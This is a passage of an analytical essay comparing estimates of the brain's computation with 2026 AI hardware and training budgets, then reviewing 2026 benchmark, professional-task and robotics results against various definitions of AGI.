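| Scaling up from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Comparing communication | 10^14 or less, up to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit, at one erased bit per operation | No more than 7 × 10^21 |

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave a probability below 10% that it takes more than 10^21. He is a philosopher by training and doesn't present this as settled science. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

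### Why a copy costs more

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom got much larger numbers in 2008, when they estimated the computation needed to emulate a human brain. Their estimates depended on how much detail the emulation has to include. A network of simple firing neurons would need 10^18 FLOP/s, a model that also covers the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches would need 10^22, and one that tracks the chemicals of the cell's metabolism would need 10^25, which is the full power of a V100 for every neuron.

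An emulation has to go through the brain's own steps, including those that make no difference to the result. To add two numbers by simulating an abacus, a computer would have to calculate the position and friction of every bead, although it could have added the numbers in a single operation. Doing an accountant's work requires only getting the totals, but anyone copying a particular accountant without knowing which details of the brain matter has to include many that may turn out not to. The high figures are therefore partly due to not knowing what can be left out. They are relevant to Chalmers's emulation argument, but advanced AI could need much less computation.

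### A chip from 2026

Google's Ironwood chip is a good comparison for the brain because *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* describes 2026 as the year of its gigawatt-scale build-out. Google gives its peak speed as about 4.6 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A full group of 9,216 chips draws nearly 10 megawatts, or roughly 1,100 watts per chip. One chip's peak speed is therefore more than four times what Carlsmith thought was probably enough, and the chip uses about 54 times as much power as a brain.

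At that efficiency, the various estimates would require these amounts of power:

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10^15 | 240 watts |
| Emulation with simple firing neurons | 10^18 | 240 kilowatts |
| Emulation with detailed electrical behaviour | 10^22 | 2.4 gigawatts |
| Emulation with metabolism | 10^25 | 2.4 terawatts |

The last figure is about two-thirds of the world's average electricity generation. An emulation might also need numbers more precise than 8-bit, which would raise its power use.

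*The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes chips' published speeds as a theoretical ceiling, far above what developers achieve. A program running at 20% of Ironwood's peak speed would still perform about 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is close to Carlsmith's figure.

Memory is a bigger problem. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take 100 terabytes. According to Nesov, the smallest groups of Ironwood chips have 256 chips and 50 terabytes between them, so storing that much would take two groups, or 512 chips. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network in the 2000s, he could not store the roughly 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so his program recomputed the wiring at every step. A program that matches human abilities may not need a number for every synapse, but a single chip that is fast enough could easily have too little memory. Even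 512 chips are a small part of a modern data centre.

### A lifetime of learning

Running a finished system is much cheaper than training it. A well-known image-recognition network called ResNet-152 takes about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. People also learn for years before they can do most jobs, so training is better compared with a lifetime than with a second of thought. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, and at 10^15 FLOP/s this gives

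10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the people Carlsmith had consulted, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Nesov replied that the largest Claude models may still have used more than that. A model trained with 10^26 operations would have used about 100 times as much computation as thirty years of human learning.

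This comparison is very rough. Carlsmith's full range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, gives between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP over thirty years. At the high end, a person would use as much computation as the model. The brain figure is also an estimate of what would probably be enough to imitate a brain, whereas Kaplan's is a count of operations that computers actually did.

The two learners also start from different places. A baby inherits a brain shaped by evolution, and the 10^24 figure leaves out the computation that took. A language model usually starts from random numbers, but Anthropic's researchers chose its design after many experiments, and its training text records what billions of people had already learned. The results differ too. A model can read dozens of languages and has seen far more text than anyone could read, but it doesn't remember last week as a thirty-year-old does.

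Still, the comparison helps answer the objection that present models fall short of people because computers can't yet do as much processing as a person does in growing up. That objection could be right only if the brain is near or above the top of Carlsmith's range. Otherwise the models have had enough processing, and they probably need better methods or different data instead. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, which fits this explanation.

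### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on making AI models more efficient, thinks that hardware will stop AGI anyway. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, complains that people discuss AI as if it consisted only of ideas. A passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025) blames this partly on "Oxford-style philosophy" and puts the correction in three words: "computation is physical". His case goes roughly like this:

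1. To compute with two pieces of information, a machine has to bring them together, and moving them takes time and energy that increase with distance.
2. Chips keep most of their memory apart from the circuits that do arithmetic. Faster arithmetic therefore helps less and less, because the circuits spend their time waiting for data. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck.
3. Recent gains have come largely from changes that can't go on for long, such as using 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.
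4. Each further step in a model's ability takes several times as much computation as the last.
5. If hardware stops improving at that pace, progress will slow to a crawl before anyone reaches AGI.

Dan Fu of UC San Diego and the company Together AI replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers leave most of their existing hardware idle, because training runs use only about 20% of a chip's peak speed. He also argued that models lag behind hardware. Building a cluster, training a model on it and releasing the result takes months, so the best available models show what the previous generation of chips could do. When the two debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu added that AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how well a chip is used. He considered writing them about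 the hardest programming there is.

Fu is probably right that there was plenty of room left in late 2025, but his reply doesn't refute Dettmers. Going from 20% to full use is a fivefold gain that developers can make only once, like the gain from switching to smaller numbers. Kaplan's figures are a more serious problem for Dettmers, because they show models advancing the frontier without the enormous training runs that outsiders had assumed. The claim that each step in ability takes several times as much computation holds only if the algorithms stay the same. Dettmers could answer that improvements in algorithms will run out too, though nobody knows when. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that software could improve by a factor of about 10^12, but any such figure is speculative.

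Most of the limits Dettmers describes are limits of present chips. Forethought estimates that chips of the current kind can improve about 100-fold, and that the improvement could reach about a million-fold if chip technology approaches Landauer's limit. An Ironwood chip uses about 2.4 × 10^−13 joules for each operation, which is about 80 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, or ten million times the minimum for erasing eight. Engineers may never close much of that gap, but Landauer's principle doesn't prevent them from doing so.

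The von Neumann bottleneck isn't a law of nature, since the brain's synapses store information where they use it. In an earlier forum comment, posted as tim_dettmers, Dettmers wrote that the brain packs in computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer people will ever design. He argued that a silicon version would overheat, and that nobody could manufacture it even if they solved the cooling problem. He may be right about silicon, but his argument is against a computer as small and efficient as a brain, and a machine that fills a warehouse could still do an accountant's job.

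The disagreement with Carlsmith is largely about how much computation the brain does. Dettmers once estimated that it performs about 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's figure. Reaching that speed would take about 220,000 Ironwood chips running at their peak, which would draw around 240 megawatts. If programs reached only a fifth of each chip's peak speed, it would take five times as many chips and 1.2 gigawatts. Companies were planning sites of that size in 2026. Distances within such a site wouldn't be a serious obstacle, because neurons work on a scale of milliseconds and a signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in one millisecond. Moving enough data between the chips would be much harder, and using a city's electricity supply to run one artificial accountant would make no commercial sense, but building such a system would not break any law of physics.

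## What the AI systems of 2026 can and cannot do

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that when people look back and ask when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model", according to Information Age. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared on X that AGI had arrived. He mentioned that OpenAI had trained the model on 100,000 Nvidia chips, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. TechSpot (2026) noted that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. The first time, he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

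Neither man defined AGI, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. For some of the older tests, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. One is Turing's imitation game. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges who chatted briefly with GPT-4.5 and a person took the model for the human 73% of the time. Another is the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't account for. This was demanding when programmers wrote every rule. It is now too easy to be informative, because nobody can trace in detail how a large trained network produces almost any of its outputs.

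Someone can also declare AGI by choosing a low enough standard. The consultancy Forrester agreed in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that AGI had arrived, but its first stage of AGI only has to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Most researchers would call such a system narrow.

### Games without instructions

Brockman's best evidence was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and they are scored on both finishing the games and using few actions. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, says that humans can solve all the games. It means that at least two people without special training have solved each one, so a typical person might not be able to solve them all.

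In May 2026, the best models could hardly play the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus identified within six moves that one control rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. Both models also repeatedly misidentified new games as familiar ones such as Tetris. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model of that name had scored 30.2% by late July.

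Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the games and 99.9% with OpenAI's own settings, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard software, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's settings also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. With those settings, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it leaves out anyone who gave up.

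Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the higher score relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies' models, since they all get the same software. But the higher score is more relevant to what a machine can do, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. In a similar dispute over an earlier OpenAI model, François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, told The Decoder that general-purpose settings were fair if every customer could use them and nobody had developed them for the test.

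OpenAI also changed its published score from 98.6% to 99.9% around the launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford cited shifting figures like this as a sign of "benchmaxxing", rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to get the highest score. ARC Prize's results include both numbers, the first at Astra's maximum reasoning effort and the second at a lower setting, so OpenAI seems to have replaced one real result with a better one. The difference is trivial here, but the choice of setting would matter more with the standard software, where Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

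ARC Prize called Astra a step change but would not call it AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Still, ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing much more trial and error than people even after they learned to finish the games. Six months after the test came out, Astra could finish them without that much trial and error.

### Professional work

Scores are much lower on work that people do for a living. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, 2026) describes a test that more than 250 industry experts helped build because high benchmark scores had not led to much useful deployment in many professions. Its tasks come from 55 non-physical industries and have outcomes that graders can check.

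The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* shows that Astra fully passed 34.2% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fully passed 38.2%. The 59.3% that news reports gave for Astra includes partial credit. Full passes matter because a client has little use for an incomplete set of accounts.

The newest models do somewhat better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the original Astra and 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These figures also include partial credit. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that Fable's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks, which makes the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable less certain.

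People fail some tasks too, so a pass rate doesn't show how a system compares with them. The Center for AI Safety had human evaluators compare AI agents' work on whole projects with work by paid professionals. When it released the test, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than Fable 5.2. Some of that sixfold improvement came from better software around the models. The professional still did better work on about five projects out of six.

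Reliability is a separate problem. On a test about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts and got the rest wrong at least once. Results also depend on which product people use to access a model. On a test of building financial models, Snorkel AI lists the original Astra at 15.8% in Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

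### Working and learning for weeks

These results are little evidence of how well AI systems handle jobs that last for weeks. Astra spent 146 hours on Agents' Last Exam, roughly an hour per task. Early in 2026, Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that almost anyone could manage a project of more than two or three days, such as having a bathroom redecorated, better than a model could. He added that models couldn't learn from experience beyond what fit in their context window, about a week's worth.

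Some of Todd's other examples are out of date. He wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation, but Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. His point about learning is harder to dismiss. Astra learns the rules of a game while playing it, but the test doesn't require it to remember anything a month later. An AI system that had to reread a company's files every week would be of limited use as an employee, however quickly it read.

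Long-term memory storage was also the ability on which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that better ways of storing and retrieving a model's thoughts can greatly improve its performance without changing the model. It is unclear whether the same approach would work over months, when a system would also have to decide what to forget and which old conclusions to revise.

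### Proofs of famous open problems

AI systems have done best, relative to people, in mathematics. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check. The stronger model's achievement shows that a machine can do this kind of work, though, as AGI Society points out, it doesn't show that Astra is AGI.

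In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The same month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

Finding a deep proof used to be a standard example of something machines would never do. Lucas allowed for machines that surpass people at most mathematics, so these results don't refute him. They are harder to reconcile with Penrose's view that mathematical understanding depends on a process no program can carry out. If programs can find proofs that experts failed to find for decades, it is hard to see which mathematical tasks require that process.

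Success in mathematics may not carry over to other work. A proof checker can check within seconds whether a model's argument is valid, so developers can train the model on enormous numbers of attempts with reliable feedback. Nobody can grade a headteacher's decisions that quickly and reliably. People also posed the mathematical problems that the models worked on. Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that matching human intelligence would require AI to produce breakthrough conjectures of its own, which he considered much harder than proving existing ones.

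### Whether the scores mean anything

Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores are poor evidence against their view that AGI is impossible. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best models scored around 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the solutions had been in their training data, a problem called contamination.

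Contamination raises a model's score, but many of the flaws were tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers it. The 59.4% is therefore not an estimate of how much the scores were inflated. OpenAI also chose the 138 problems because a model kept failing them, so the figure doesn't estimate the share of flawed problems in the whole set.

Landgrebe and Smith have better evidence in SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. When it was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while similar models scored more than 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder. They cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination, and they conclude that contamination can rarely be ruled out.

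A model that proves a new theorem can't have memorized the proof, because the proof didn't exist when the model was trained. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the training data contained the techniques and the model only recombined them. That may be true, but mathematicians also learn most of their techniques from other people's work, and combining them in the right way is usually the difficult part.

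The proofs also count against a prediction by Landgrebe and Smith, who expect tests with unseen material to show that machines can't cope with sequences missing from their training data. A long proof of an open problem is such a sequence, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence but don't show that it is impossible.

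Even without contamination, a single score can mislead, because results depend on which test is used and which version of it. OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that span several programs, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) got 69% with its own version of the test. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on the same firm's general index, the same as OpenAI's previous model, even though its ARC-AGI-3 result was a large advance.

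### Physical tasks

Most definitions of AGI leave out physical skills, but Nilsson's employment test and the coffee test attributed to Steve Wozniak include them. In the coffee test, a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis tested nine language models on ten household and industrial tasks, with each model controlling a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. With partial credit it scored 71, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5 and the better of two Gemini 4 models at 46.2. All nine models could steer the robot around packages in a warehouse, but none got a single item of laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put away a total of five dishes. The main difficulty was grasping.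 Whenever the robot put a box on a shelf, it had pressed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it.

Part of the problem is how the model is connected to the robot. The models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate program kept it balanced. Anthropic found in July that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that already handles the movement. In an experiment with real robot arms, the original Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts. With the same model and better control software, it succeeded in all ten and took about a quarter of the time.

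But the connection can't be the whole explanation. A test called Robots' Last Exam includes 16 complete jobs in simulated workplaces, such as preparing a drink in a café. According to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026), no model finished any of them with a realistic robot body. In an easier version, the models controlled free-floating grippers instead of a full body, but Claude Fable 5.2 finished only five jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra one. The models did much better on short, separate tasks, so their weakness seems to be partly cognitive, because they struggle to carry out many steps without a mistake that spoils the rest of the job.

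Specialised robots come closer to passing the coffee test. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the company Figure reported in September that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had not trained in, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) notes that even the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes, whereas rebuilding an engine takes hours. Language models are also slow at controlling robots. Astra pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, and that is too slow to catch a falling cup.

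### What the doubters deny

Many prominent researchers doubt that AGI has arrived or is close, but few think it is impossible. Hassabis said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs, and listed the main gaps as learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade. Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that the gap in learning from a few examples has since narrowed a good deal, but the evidence of progress on memory and continual learning is much weaker.

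Yann LeCun said at the same meeting that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, because they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. He is rejecting only this method of building AI, since he has founded a company to build AI that learns such predictions from video. His claim looks too strong for simple worlds, because ARC Prize found that Astra wrote itself compact notes on where the objects in a game were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. The unwashed laundry supports his view better, but it doesn't show that the method can never work.

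The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked researchers a similar question for a report it published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They too were judging a method, and they answered before the release of every model discussed here except GPT-4.5. We also don't know what they counted as a current approach, and some who expected bigger models to fail might not have been thinking of models that practise reasoning at length and use tools.

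Gary Marcus disputes when and how AGI will be achieved, but not whether it is possible. He has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks. In a first reaction to Astra, quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called it impressive and said that its use of symbolic models of the world vindicated him. But he rejected Huang's announcement and pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet about the end of 2027. They agreed that a system able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. One task is to turn proofs written for mathematicians into a form that a computer can check, which Astra has done at least once. Others, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, are further off or at least harder to judge.

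Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Putting a sock in a washing machine seems to be one, if physical tasks count. Of these critics, only Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine will ever have general intelligence.

### Which definitions are met

The table applies the main task-based definitions to the systems of December 2026. "Untested" means that the definition requires a measurement nobody has published for the newest models.

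| Definition | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game, in short conversations | Met | Judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human |
| Level 1, "Emerging" (Morris and colleagues) | Met | Language models reached it by 2023 |
| As general as an individual human (Chen and colleagues) | Met, in their judgement | Expert-level results in several fields |
| Level 2, "Competent" (Morris and colleagues) | Probably unmet | Professionals did better than Fable 5 on most projects |
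| OpenAI's charter | Unmet | Systems don't outperform people at most paid work |
| 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation (Forecasting Research Institute) | Unmet | Low pass rates on professional tasks |
| Nilsson's employment test | Unmet | The same, and robots can't do most manual jobs |
| Competent cook in any kitchen (Marcus) | Unmet | Models can barely load a dishwasher |
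| All human cognitive abilities, including the highest creativity (Hassabis) | Unmet | Little evidence of learning or working independently for months |
| 100 points on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested | GPT-5 scored 57, with no published scores for newer models |
| Profile of ten faculties against a human sample (Burnell and colleagues) | Untested | No published profile of a real system |
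| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Untested as a whole | Astra matched people on one set of games |
| Advanced AI: all or nearly all human cognitive tasks, at least as well as humans | Unmet | Failures on long professional work |
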